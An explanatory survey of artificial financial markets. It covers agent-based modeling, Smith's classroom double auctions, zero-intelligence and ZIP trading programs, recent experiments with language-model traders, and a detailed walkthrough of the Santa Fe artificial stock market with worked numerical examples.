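# What Artificial Trading Agents Reveal About Emergent Behavior in Populations of AI Agents

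## What an artificial market is and what counts as emergent behavior

An artificial market is a computer simulation in which many traders, following their own rules, buy and sell an asset, and their combined orders determine its price. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have built such markets since the late 1980s, mostly to study events that no single trader intends, such as long price rises that end in a fall, periods of turbulence, and crashes that occur without news. The method is a form of agent-based modeling. According to Axtell and Farmer's survey, *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, the defining feature of this approach is that the modeler writes rules for the individuals and leaves the behavior of the whole unspecified. Conventional economic models usually start with an equilibrium and derive the behavior of the whole from it.

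For most of this history, the traders were short pieces of code. Some are now large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Financial firms have also begun to use these models for advice and trading. Researchers can therefore now use artificial markets to find out, at little expense, whether a population of AI agents does things that tests of one agent at a time would miss.

### The parts of the market

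Every artificial market has traders, an asset that pays an income, a rule that turns orders into a price, and a rule for how the traders learn from what has happened. *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2008) put six people in a small market for 50 periods and asked them to forecast the price of a share. Many later studies reuse this market, including *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the six people with language models.

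The share pays an average dividend of 3 per period, and money not invested in it earns 5% interest per period. Participants only forecast the price. A computer turns each forecast into an order, with higher forecasts producing larger orders, and then calculates the price. Participants see past prices and their own forecasts and earnings, but not the other forecasts or the price formula. An exact forecast earns 1,300 points, a miss of 3.5 earns 975, and a miss of 7 or more earns nothing. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* that this design is useful because the computer does all the trading, so the data show only how people form expectations.

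Human participants bring their own way of learning to a market, but in a simulation the designer has to supply the learning rule as a formula, a search procedure or a trained model.

### Fundamental value and rational expectations

The dividend and the interest rate determine what the share is worth, which economists call its fundamental value. The share pays 3 per period on average, and 60 in savings at 5% earns the same amount, so the share is worth 60. Adding up what each future dividend is worth today gives the same answer. A dividend of 3 due next period is worth 3/1.05, or 2.86, today; the one after that is worth 2.72, the next 2.59, and the endless series adds up to 60.

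Nothing forces the price to equal the fundamental value of 60. In this market the price is the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is 69.52, so a forecast 10 above the fundamental value misses the price by only 0.48. The market pulls the price back toward 60, but the pull is weak because the interest rate is only 5%.

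The usual benchmark for traders' behavior in this market is rational expectations, an idea the economist John Muth introduced in 1961. Traders have rational expectations when their forecasts are right on average, given how the market works. A constant price of 60 qualifies, because if traders expect 60, the price will be 60. Other price paths also qualify. Suppose the price starts at 75 and its excess over 60 grows by 5% each period. The price reaches 232 after 50 periods, and every forecast is correct, because the gain in price makes up for a dividend that shrinks relative to the price. Economists rule out these "rational bubbles" by also requiring that the present value of the price in the far future shrink to zero, which leaves a constant price of 60 as the only solution.

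The benchmark is useful because it gives an exact price without any theory of psychology, so researchers can measure departures from that price. Arthur (1995), in *Complexity in Economic and Financial Markets*, explains that if traders share the same correct view of future dividends, the price already contains all usable information, nobody profits consistently from studying past prices, and the price drops only on bad news.

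Arthur objects to the assumption that traders share the same expectations. The price today depends on what traders expect, which depends on what they think others expect. Arthur illustrates this with a game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. The only rational-expectations outcome is for everyone to choose zero. But a player who suspects that even one other person will choose something else should not choose zero, and anyone who foresees that suspicion should adjust as well. More intelligence does not help, because players still can't know what the others expect. Arthur argues that real traders instead try out rules and keep those that work, and the consequences are hard to calculate except by simulation. Most builders of artificial markets accept this argument but still use 60 as the benchmark for their results.

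### How orders become a price

The simplest rule is a clearing rule. The program collects what every trader would buy or sell at each possible price and picks the price at which purchases equal sales. The formula in the example above is a clearing rule.

With a price-impact rule, the price instead moves in proportion to the surplus of buying over selling, and demand and supply need not match. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, write out a version from the work of Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi:

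price change in percent = α × [*N*f × (*V* − *P*) + *N*c × (*P* − *P*previous)] + noise

Here *V* is the fundamental value and *P* is the current price. *N*f is the number of value investors, who buy below *V* and sell above it, and *N*c is the number of trend followers, who buy after a rise and sell after a fall. The factor α sets how strongly orders move the price. With 100 traders of each type, *V* at 60, α at 0.01, and a price that has just risen from 59 to 62, value investors contribute −200 and trend followers +300. The price therefore rises by another 1% even though it is already above *V*.

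An order book copies how electronic exchanges work. Traders post offers to buy or sell a quantity at a stated price, and the program matches them by best price and then by time of arrival. Suppose the book holds 100 shares for sale at 60.10, 100 at 60.20 and 100 at 61.50. An order to buy 250 shares at any price uses up the two cheaper offers and pushes the last price to 61.50. If the book had held 250 shares at 60.10, the whole order would have been filled at that price. Choi and Choi consider clearing rules sufficient for studying the broad movement of prices, but hold that studying sudden crashes or high-frequency trading requires an order book, where gaps between offers cause large price jumps.

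### Emergence, and how to test for it

Emergent behavior is a pattern of the whole group that isn't written into any single agent's rules. If a programmer tells every trader to sell at noon and the price drops at noon, the drop is not emergent. Axtell and Farmer's simplest example comes from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation. Equal numbers of households of two colors live on a 50-by-50 grid. A household is content if at least three of its eight neighbors share its color, and otherwise it moves to a place where it would be content. The grid sorts itself into large single-color areas, although no household wants that.

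Choi and Choi quote a maxim of the modeler Joshua Epstein: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Growing a pattern in a simulation only partly explains it, because a run shows that certain rules are enough to produce the pattern, not that they are needed. Quite different rules may produce it too. Researchers therefore also need to remove the interaction between traders, or change one rule, and see whether the pattern disappears. They can remove the interaction by giving each trader a recorded series of prices, so that no order affects what anyone else sees.

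A laboratory experiment in Amsterdam is a clean example of changing one rule. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) reports on 78 people who forecast prices in 13 markets of six people each. Some markets worked like the share market above, where high forecasts raise the price. Others worked like a crop market, where producers who expect a high price grow more and so lower it. Kirchkamp's *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback”* gives the formulas. The price is 20/21 × (3 + average forecast) in the share market and 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) in the crop market, plus a small random term in both. Before the random term, both give 60 when everyone forecasts 60, and both respond to changes in the forecast with the same strength. An average forecast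 of 70 gives a price of 69.52 in the share market and 50.48 in the crop market.

The crop and share markets differed only in whether higher forecasts raised or lowered the price. In the journal version, *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009), prices converged quickly to 60 in the crop markets but fluctuated widely in the share markets. Since the task and the pay were the same, the forecasters' apparent irrationality in the share markets cannot fully explain the instability.

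### The statistical patterns of real markets

Researchers also want to know whether a simulated market resembles a real one. They usually check it against a list of stylized facts, which are statistical regularities that recur across many assets and countries. Most modelers use the 11 listed by Cont (2001) in *Empirical properties of asset returns*. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, checked all 11 on the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index, using every trade over 103 days from October 2018 to March 2019. In the table, a return is the percentage change in price over some interval, and volatility is the size of such changes regardless of direction.

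| Stylized fact | In plain words | In the Dow stocks? |
|---|---|---|
| No autocorrelation of returns | Beyond about 20 minutes, a rise says almost nothing about whether the next move is up or down | Yes |
| Fat tails | Extreme moves are far more common than a bell curve allows | Yes |
| Gain/loss asymmetry | Prices show large falls but no equally large rises | No |
| Aggregational Gaussianity | Over longer intervals, returns look more like a bell curve | Yes |
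| Intermittency | Large moves come in irregular bursts | Yes |
| Volatility clustering | Turbulent periods follow turbulent ones, and calm follows calm | Yes |
| Conditional fat tails | Some extreme moves remain after a correction for clustering | Yes |
| Slow decay of volatility correlation | The size of a move stays related to the size of moves long afterwards | Yes |
| Leverage effect | Volatility is higher after prices fall | No |
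| Volume and volatility | Heavy trading and large moves occur together | Yes, measured by the clock; not trade by trade |
| Asymmetry in timescales | Volatility over long intervals predicts volatility over short ones better than the reverse | No |

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and grows with the share of extreme moves. For one-minute returns of the Dow stocks, it ranged from 10 to more than 1,000. The three failures are less conclusive, since the data cover five months of intraday trading in large American companies, and earlier work had found one form of gain/loss asymmetry in stock indices but not in single stocks. Still, they suggest that a simulation of one stock should not be judged less realistic for lacking those three facts. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues mention a "speculation game" model that reproduces all 11 facts except gain/loss asymmetry.

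Matching the list is little evidence of the cause, because modelers have obtained fat tails and clustering from traders who imitate each other, from traders who switch strategies, and from traders who are merely slow to react. *Heterogeneity and feedback in an agent-based market model* gets similar patterns from traders who do not imitate each other and interact only through the price, so herding is not necessary. *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (2026) describes a larger-scale test that removes features from the model. Versions whose traders both differ in their preferences and learn reproduce all the key stylized facts, while versions with only one of those features miss some.

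### Three generations of traders

The earliest artificial traders follow fixed rules. At one extreme, they place random orders within a budget, but more often they are value investors or trend followers. Some models let traders switch between a few such strategies according to recent profit, though the set of strategies never changes. In the formula of William Brock and Cars Hommes, each strategy's share of the traders is proportional to exp(β × profit), where β measures how readily they switch. If one of two strategies earned 1 and the other 0, the more profitable one attracts 73% of traders when β is 1 and more than 99% when β is 5.

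In the next generation of models, traders change their own rules. Some use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better forecasting rules, recombines and mutates them, and drops the worse ones, as in the Santa Fe artificial stock market. Others use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. *Stock price formation* (2019) uses traders that learn this way and examines what happens to the market when they copy the best or worst investor, or when increasing numbers of them trade at random. The survey *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* points out that learning in a market differs from most machine learning, where the data are fixed, because a trader who learns changes the prices that all the others are learning from.

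Language models are the newest kind of artificial trader, and nobody writes their forecasting rules. In Saxena and colleagues' experiment, each model receives the instructions given to the human participants, the price history, its own earnings and its last two answers, and replies with a justification and a number. Other designs are hybrids, such as *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), in which the language model decides whether to buy or sell and fixed rules set the price of the order. This design is meant to capture loss aversion, which is hard to put into a formula because what an investor regards as a loss shifts with the history of the market.

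Choi and Choi are wary of language-model traders because the models' answers differ from run to run, the models sometimes invent events, small changes in wording can alter the result, and the cost of running them keeps markets small. They recommend classical models as the baseline and language models as an exploratory addition. This advice is sensible when a language model stands in for a human investor, but it matters less when the language model is itself being studied.

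### Traders, rules or interaction

When a market of language-model traders produces fat tails, the cause may be partly how strongly trades move prices, and not only human habits the models have picked up, such as following trends and copying others. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) collected trading decisions from two language models and fitted a simple trader to them. The fitted trader followed trends, copied its peers and sold after gains. In a market with moderate price impact, its returns were close to a bell curve, with excess kurtosis near zero. With a stronger impact, the same trader produced excess kurtosis above 7. The experimenters chose the strength of the impact, so the result does not show which setting is realistic, but it does show that the traders' habits alone do not determine whether extreme moves occur.

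Any bubble, crash or period of calm in these simulations may come partly from the traders, partly from the market's rules, and partly from the traders' effect on one another. Changing the traders while keeping the price rule, or changing the price rule while keeping the traders, helps separate the first two. The effect of interaction is harder to isolate, and it matters most in mixed populations. Saxena and colleagues ran markets that combined several language models and found that prices in the same set-up could settle at the fundamental value in one run and form repeated bubbles in another.

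## How much order the trading rules produce by themselves

For more than sixty years, researchers have run much the same small market with different traders: first students, then programs that bid at random, then programs with a simple learning rule, and recently language models. Because the rules change little between experiments, the results give an idea of how much of a market's order comes from the rules and how much from the traders.

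The market is a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out offers at the same time, and a trade happens when someone accepts a price from the other side. In an ordinary auction, only the buyers call out prices. An electronic order book is one form of double auction. Almost every major financial market uses a double auction, according to Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government.

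### Smith's classroom markets

The economist Vernon Smith began running double auctions with students in 1955. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) describes ten of them. Each student received a card with a private limit, which was the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept for one unit of an imaginary good. Profit was the difference between this limit and the trade price, though in most tests nobody received money. Anyone could raise a hand and call out a price. After five to ten minutes the period ended, and the market reopened with the same limits.

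In the first test, 11 buyers and 11 sellers held cards running from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25. The competitive price, at which as many buyers are willing to buy as sellers are willing to sell, was $2.00, with six of each. At a higher price, some willing sellers find no buyer and have a reason to undercut the others. At a lower price, buyers have a reason to outbid each other. None of the students could calculate the competitive price, because they saw only their own cards, but the average price still moved from $1.80 in the first period to $2.03 in the last. Smith also measured α, the typical distance of prices from the competitive price as a percentage of that price. It fell from 11.8 to 3.5, or from about 24 cents to 7 cents.

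Two of the ten tests did not settle at the predicted price. In one, every seller had the same minimum price of $3.10, so the competitive price left them no profit, and prices stayed about 20 cents too high. When Smith repeated that market and paid traders their profits in cash, plus five cents per trade, the price reached $3.10 by the second period. In the other test, only sellers could call out prices. Some buyers overpaid in the first period and then refused high offers, and the average price fell to $2.12, below the competitive price of $2.25. It moved back toward $2.25 as soon as buyers could bid too. Smith tentatively concluded that even small groups tend to reach the competitive price if they can't collude and if all bids, offers and trades are public.

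Smith's buyers could not resell what they bought, so they had no reason to guess what others would pay later. Such guessing causes the trouble in the share market described earlier. A double auction for a good that people use up is therefore an easier test than a share market, where both people and language models can produce bubbles.

### Traders who bid at random

Smith's students were presumably trying to make a profit. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested whether that mattered by replacing the people with programs that had no strategy. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reviews the experiment and the work that followed it. The programs drew every bid and offer at random from the whole numbers 1 to 200. One version could trade at a loss, and the other could not quote a price that would lose it money. Gode and Sunder compared both versions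 with business students in five markets, each with 12 traders and different supply and demand.

Efficiency is the profit all traders make together as a share of the most they could make. For example, a small market might have four buyers with limits of $10, $8, $6 and $4, and four sellers with limits of $1, $3, $5 and $7. The price of a trade only divides the gain between buyer and seller, so the total gain depends on who trades. It is largest when the first three buyers trade with the first three sellers. If they all trade at one price, that price must be between $5 and $6. Together the three buyers value the goods at $24 and the three sellers' costs are $9, so the gain is $15.

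Without a ban on losses, random traders keep trading until everyone has traded, including the $4 buyer and the $7 seller. The total gain is then $28 minus $16, or $12, and efficiency is 80%. With the ban, efficiency can't fall below 80%, provided trading continues until no allowed trade is left.

The ban also makes the buyers with the highest limits more likely to trade first, though nobody in the market intends this. Suppose buyers draw bids evenly between zero and their limit, and sellers draw offers evenly between their limit and $10. One bid from the $10 buyer then has a 45% chance of matching or beating one offer from the $1 seller. For the $4 buyer, the chance is 12.5%.

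In Gode and Sunder's markets, the random traders with the ban were close to 99% efficient, about the same as the students, and their prices converged on the competitive price. Without the ban, efficiency was about 90% and prices did not converge. In a follow-up the next year, people who had traded in the auction wrote programs to trade for them. Foresight reports no significant difference in efficiency between the people, their programs and random traders.

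Human traders' individual profits were closer than the random traders' to what the competitive price would give. Their profits also tended to move closer to that level over successive days, while the random traders' profits showed no such improvement. Sunder (2023) makes the general point in *The importance of structural rationality* that some market outcomes are sensitive to traders' intelligence while others barely depend on it.

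### Where random traders fail

The high efficiency also depends on giving traders many attempts to trade. In the example, the $6 buyer and the $5 seller ought to trade, but a single random bid and offer from them match only one time in 60. Gode and Sunder's program gave them more chances by clearing all standing bids and offers after every trade and having everyone draw again. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes these fresh draws and finds that the ban on losses no longer produces high efficiency. The double auction still does better than the other trading procedures in which traders act one after another. Learning greatly raises efficiency without the fresh draws but slightly lowers it with them.

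In the best-known criticism, *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can be far from the competitive price when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other, and that a probability calculation predicts how far. Gode and Sunder happened to choose markets in which the two prices are close.

In an extreme case, all sellers have a limit of $2, all buyers have a limit of $10, and there are more sellers than buyers. Sellers who want to make a sale should undercut each other until the price is $2, but random traders never learn to do this. If one buyer and one seller draw prices up to $10 until they agree, the average price is $6. With more traders the average shifts, but nothing drives it to $2. Efficiency is still perfect, because every trade produces a total gain of $8 whatever the price. Wrong prices therefore don't always mean low efficiency,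 although Foresight, which Cliff co-wrote, treats them as a sign of it.

Cliff and Bruten then asked how much intelligence would be enough. Their program, Zero-Intelligence-Plus (ZIP), quotes its limit plus or minus a profit margin and adjusts the margin in response to market activity. A seller with a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10% asks $2.20. If another seller accepts a bid of $2.10, the first seller's price looks too high and the margin shrinks. The program moves the price part of the way toward a target, using a standard rule from early machine learning that Cliff (2008) calls Widrow-Hoff learning. If it moved 30% of the way to $2.10, the new price would be $2.17. Even this little intelligence brought prices significantly closer to those of human traders, including in markets where random traders fail.

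### People and programs in one auction

By the late 1990s, markets of people and markets of programs had both reached nearly perfect efficiency, so mixed markets could be expected to do the same. At IBM, Das, Hanson and colleagues ran the first test of a mixed market (*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, 2001). They used modified versions of ZIP and of a second program, which estimates from recent trades how likely each price is to be accepted and picks the one with the highest expected profit. Each of the six experiments had equal numbers of people and programs. So that people could compete, the programs slept for about one second between actions, or about five in the slow version, unless market events woke them earlier.

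The programs made more profit than the people in all six experiments. Foresight reports average profits of 10,381 for the programs and 7,358 for the people. The programs earned 102.6% of what they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the competitive price, and the people earned 87.6%. A group can exceed 100% by getting better prices at the other group's expense, but the programs' excess was much smaller than the people's shortfall, so most of the profit the people missed went to neither group.

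Prices also stayed far from the competitive price, though people and programs had each found it when trading among themselves, so the traders' ability does not easily explain the result. Marco De Luca and Cliff repeated the experiment ten years later and again found that programs beat people. But when they let orders arrive gradually, instead of all at the start of each period, the programs' advantage was no longer clear. Some of the gap therefore came from the experiment's design.

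What people know about the other traders may matter too. Foresight describes 18 sessions run by Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt, some with only people and some with simple trading programs added. Markets were more efficient when people knew that programs were present. When they didn't know, mixed markets were less efficient than markets with only people.

### Language models in Smith's market

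Language models are far more capable than ZIP in almost every respect, but in their first test in Smith's auction, ChatGPT-4 traders did not reach the competitive price (Jia and Yuan, 2024, *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*). Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tried again with newer models, repeated runs and stricter auction rules.

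The experiment followed Smith's first test, with 11 buyers, 11 sellers, the same limits and a competitive price of $2.00. Each market contained copies of a single model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had ten runs of five rounds. On each turn, the program picked a trader who had not yet traded that round and let it quote a price. A quote counted only if it improved on the best one so far, and if it met the other side's best price, the trade went through at once. A round lasted at most 300 turns. The models were told to maximize profit and that there was a cap on orders, but not how large the cap was. They saw all past quotes and trades, but not the other traders' limits.

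| Traders | Trades, first to last round | Average price | Scatter (α) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 5 to 6 | $1.80 to $2.03 | 11.8 to 3.5 | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | $2.33 to $2.13 | 27.6 to 11.7 | 79% to 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 to 4.1 | $1.94 to $2.24 | 24.7 to 28.1 | 83% to 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 to 3.5 | $2.00 to $1.82 | 20.1 to 15.6 | 47% to 67% |

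None of the models fully converged, and in every round their prices were more scattered than the students' prices. Only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily, as the students did, and after five rounds its prices were about as scattered as the students' prices were at the start. But the human figures come from a single session, so small differences from them mean little.

GPT-5.4's traders made the fewest trades. They usually improved the best price by one cent and waited until the gap between bid and offer had almost closed. At that pace, closing a one-dollar gap takes 100 of the 300 turns. In their worst round, they made only 2.2 trades on average and efficiency was 36%. The same number of trades could have reached 64% if the buyers and sellers with the most to gain had made them, so some of the loss came from the wrong traders being matched. Gemini's traders accepted the other side's price when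 the gap was still about 50 cents. They made more trades than GPT-5.4's, but at widely scattered prices.

In markets of GPT-5.4 mini, buyers and sellers behaved differently even though their limits were symmetric. More than 90% of the sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of the buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. Since the market treats both sides alike, the difference must come from how the model plays each role. This difference is consistent with prices staying above $2.00 in every round.

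The models also reacted strongly to the first quote. When one side quoted first, GPT-5.4 traders on the other side almost always began at their own limit, which left them no profit, although they could have started with a better price and revised it later. The pattern was partly reversed with GPT-5.4 mini.

Only Gemini's written reasoning was available. It contained more words about strategy and maximizing when its traders made small improvements, and more about urgency and securing the trade when they accepted a price. Struski and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because the written reasoning may not reflect what drives the decision.

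Surprisingly, the smaller model did better. The experiment compared only two sizes of one company's model, so it shows that a more capable model can produce a worse market under the same rules, but not that larger models trade worse in general. The result also makes collusion harder to study, because prices above the competitive level are weaker evidence of collusion if language models miss that level even without colluding.

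Random traders probably do well partly because they don't try to maximize their profit. A buyer with a limit of $10 who bids at random between zero and $10 will soon make a generous bid, and someone will accept it. A GPT-5.4 buyer with the same limit holds out for the lowest price it can get. The double auction doesn't need traders who can work out the competitive price, but it needs traders who will give up some profit to make a deal, and more capable models won't necessarily do that. It is unclear how much of the language models' shortfall comes from the 300-turn limit, because Struski and colleagues did not test random traders or people under the same rules.

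## The Santa Fe artificial stock market

Share traders must forecast what others will pay later, unlike the traders in Smith's auction, who learned from a card what a unit was worth to them. The Santa Fe artificial stock market is the best-known early simulation of traders who learn to make such forecasts. In it, 25 programs trade shares in a single company and keep revising their own forecasting rules.

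The market's builders reported that prices stayed close to the rational-expectations benchmark when traders revised their rules slowly. When traders revised them faster, they traded on past price patterns, and small bubbles and crashes emerged. Years later, another researcher traced most of the pattern-based trading to a flaw in the program.

### Why the traders guess and test

According to Telepolis' *The Simply Complex*, the idea for the market dates from around 1988, when the economist Brian Arthur and the computer scientist John Holland, who developed the genetic algorithm, shared a house while visiting the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Ehrentreich (2004), in *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model*, describes a dispute behind the project with the economists Ramon Marimon and Thomas Sargent, who argued that artificial traders would quickly learn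 the outcome that standard theory predicts. In Marimon and Sargent's simulations of how money arises, learning agents had always settled on the good that was cheapest to store, as the theory predicted. Arthur and Holland disagreed and began building the market in 1989. The physicist Richard Palmer, the computer scientist Paul Tayler and the economist Blake LeBaron joined them.

Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, start from the standard price formula, in which today's price depends on the dividend and price expected next period. If all traders make the same dividend forecasts, and all know that they do, they can keep replacing each expected price with the dividend and price expected one period later, until only expected dividends remain.

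Traders who differ can't make this substitution. Past dividends, prices and news allow many defensible statistical forecasts, so no trader can work out which one the others use. Forecasting the price then means guessing what other traders will guess about each other's guesses, and so on without end, as in the game of guessing two-thirds of the average. Arthur and colleagues conclude that traders have to behave like statisticians with unfamiliar data. They hold several hypotheses, act on the one that has predicted best, and replace those that predict badly. Arthur had already made this argument with the El Farol problem, in which people guess how crowded a bar will be.

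The same argument counts against a rival explanation of bubbles. In models with noise traders, rational traders can profit by buying into a price rise that they expect the noise traders to push further. Arthur and colleagues object that these models assume noise traders never notice their mistakes and rational traders know what the noise traders expect. In a real market, some noise traders would learn, and the rational traders would then have to guess what they now expect.

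The first version of the market set prices with a price-impact rule. At an announced price, each trader placed an order to buy or sell one share. If 100 traders wanted to buy and 50 wanted to sell, each buyer received half a share, and the price then rose in proportion to the surplus of buyers. LeBaron (2002), in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market*, recalls that the results depended heavily on how strongly the price responded. A weak response produced long trends, and a strong one made the price swing back and forth. After LeBaron joined in 1993, the team replaced this rule with a clearing rule, which every result below uses.

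### One period of trading

Each period begins with a new dividend. Random shocks move the dividend away from its average of 10, and it returns slowly, so a dividend of 10.50 is followed on average by one of 10.475. Savings earn 10% interest per period, and there are 25 shares, one for each trader.

The program then describes the state of the market with 12 yes/no signals:

- Six "fundamental" signals compare the price with the dividend. They show whether the price times the interest rate, divided by the dividend, is above 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 1 and 1.125.
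- Four "technical" signals show whether the price is above its average over the last 5, 10, 100 and 500 periods.
- Two control signals carry no information, because one is always "yes" and the other always "no".

Each trader has 100 forecasting rules, each with a condition and a formula. For each of the 12 signals, the condition requires a "yes", requires a "no" or ignores the signal. The formula forecasts next period's price plus dividend as *a* × (current price + current dividend) + *b*, and each rule has its own *a* and *b*. Several rules usually match the state of the market, and the trader uses the most accurate one. One rule ignores every signal, so the trader always has a forecast.

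The trader turns the forecast into a number of shares:

shares wanted = (forecast − 1.1 × price) / (λ × variance)

The price of a share would grow to 1.1 × price in savings, so the top of the fraction is the expected gain from holding the share instead. The variance is the rule's average squared forecasting error, and λ measures how much the trader dislikes risk. A trader buys more shares when the expected gain is larger and fewer when the rule's past errors have been larger. Joshi, Parker and Bedau, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, set λ to 0.5 in their runs of the program.

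The program then finds the price at which the traders together want exactly 25 shares. In the rational-expectations benchmark, all traders make the same forecast, the variance is about 4, and everyone holds one share. For a trader to want one share, the expected gain must be 0.5 × 4, or 2. With a dividend of 10, price + 10 − 1.1 × price = 2, so the price is 80. If traders ignored risk, the price would be 100, so the discount of 20 is their compensation for bearing it.

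After the next dividend and price are known, the program updates the average squared error of every rule that matched, giving the latest error a small weight, such as 1/75. Traders thus learn quickly which of their rules to trust, while the genetic algorithm slowly changes the rules.

### One rule worked through by hand

Arthur and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies when the price has risen over the last three periods and is not above a set multiple of the dividend. The rule forecasts that next period's price plus dividend will be 96% of this period's. In the notation above, *a* is 0.96 and *b* is 0.

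Suppose that both parts of the condition hold, the dividend is 10, and one trader uses this rule while the other 24 use the benchmark rule, which has an *a* of 0.95 and a *b* of 4.5. At a price of 80, the benchmark rule forecasts 0.95 × 90 + 4.5 = 90, and the 96% rule forecasts 86.4. If both rules have a variance of 4, each of the 24 traders wants (90 − 88)/2 = 1 share. The other trader wants (86.4 − 88)/2 = −0.8 shares, so it would sell the share it owns and 0.8 of a borrowed one.

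Together the traders want only 23.2 of the 25 shares, so the price has to fall. The forecasts depend on the current price, so they fall with it. The market clears at 79.04, where each of the other 24 traders wants 1.07 shares and the pessimist wants −0.73. One pessimist among 25 traders has lowered the price by about 1.2%.

At this price, the 96% rule forecasts 85.48. If the next period's price plus dividend is 90.48, the rule has missed by 5, and its average squared error rises from 4 to 4.28. If it misses by 5 every time, the average reaches 17.3 after 75 uses. By then the trader will probably have turned to other rules, and it would place much smaller orders whenever it still used this one.

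A rule's accuracy also depends on how many traders use it. If all 25 traders forecast 96% in every period, the price at a dividend of 10 would be 54.3, and the price plus dividend would be 64.3. The rule would forecast 61.7, an error of 2.6, which is about half its error when only one trader used it. The benchmark rule would still be more accurate, with an error of about 1.3. But the example shows how rules that look wrong can make each other more accurate if enough traders adopt them together. Arthur and colleagues expected technical trading to emerge this way.

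### How the genetic algorithm renews the rules

From time to time, the genetic algorithm discards a trader's 20 worst rules and creates 20 new ones from the remaining 80. It does this for each trader separately, and traders never see each other's rules. To choose a parent for a new rule, the program draws two rules at random and uses the better one. LeBaron points out that this mild form of selection stops a trader's rules from becoming alike too soon.

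Some new rules have two parents. For each signal, the new rule copies one parent or the other at random. If both parents require the price to be above its 5-period average, so does the new rule. If only one does, the new rule has an even chance of requiring it. The other new rules are copies of one parent with random changes, called mutations. Each signal position in the copy has a 3% chance of changing, and the program may also shift *a* and *b* slightly.

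The program ranks rules by accuracy, minus a small penalty for every signal that a rule checks. The penalty should remove any signal that doesn't improve forecasts. In the benchmark, that means every signal, because the current price and dividend are all a trader needs for the best forecast. The builders added the penalty to avoid reading too much into their results. They would conclude that technical trading had emerged only if rules checked the technical signals significantly more often than the two control signals.

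### Slow and fast learning

Before the main experiment, Arthur and colleagues gave all traders the benchmark rule as a check, and the market produced the benchmark price. In a second check, they showed the traders a ready-made series of benchmark prices, and the traders learned roughly the right values of *a* and *b*.

The experiment compared two speeds of learning. The genetic algorithm renewed each trader's rules every 1,000 periods on average in slow markets and every 250 in fast ones. The builders ran each type of market 25 times with different random numbers, and each run lasted 250,000 periods. The two types also differed in how often new rules had two parents and in how quickly accuracy scores changed, but the builders later found materially the same results when they varied only the renewal interval.

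In the slow markets, the price soon reached the benchmark, although the traders had started with random rules scattered around it. Traders held similar numbers of shares and traded little, and the technical signals gradually disappeared from their rules. In the fast markets, the use of technical signals rose until about period 150,000 and then leveled off. Informal runs of a million periods showed no sign of a decline.

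The table gives the median of the 25 runs, with excess kurtosis again as the measure of extreme moves.

| | Slow learning (every 1,000 periods) | Fast learning (every 250 periods) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of returns | 2.1002 | 2.1007 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Shares traded per 10,000 periods | 2,461 | 7,784 |

Fast learning raised trading volume from about 1% of shares per period to about 3%, and it produced slightly fat tails. Periods of large price moves and heavy trading tended to persist, and daily data for IBM's stock showed similar persistence.

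Prices hardly differed between the two types of market, however, and price moves were the same size to three digits. The benchmark price and the fast market's price looked nearly identical on one chart, except that the fast market's was a little lower because its traders faced more uncertainty. The builders had to plot the difference separately and double it to make the bubbles and crashes visible. The excess kurtosis of 0.343 is also small compared with at least 10 for the one-minute returns of the Dow stocks, and LeBaron notes that it is much higher for real daily and weekly returns too. He concludes that the market has the right qualitative features but that they are too weak.

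Arthur and colleagues suggest that turbulence comes in bursts because one trader's discovery of a better forecast changes the price, which leads other traders to switch rules, which changes the price again. To test this, they made the accuracy scores respond faster so that traders switched rules more readily, and turbulent periods became more persistent. In an early exploratory experiment, they saved the rules of successful traders and put these traders back into the market much later. The returning traders did worse than average, which indicates that the market had changed.

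They also rejected the idea that the fast market's behavior might be an artifact of the design, because the behavior persisted when they varied the parameters and the learning method. They answered the objection that they had built in technical trading by supplying the signals, saying that they had only made such trading possible and that the penalty discouraged it.

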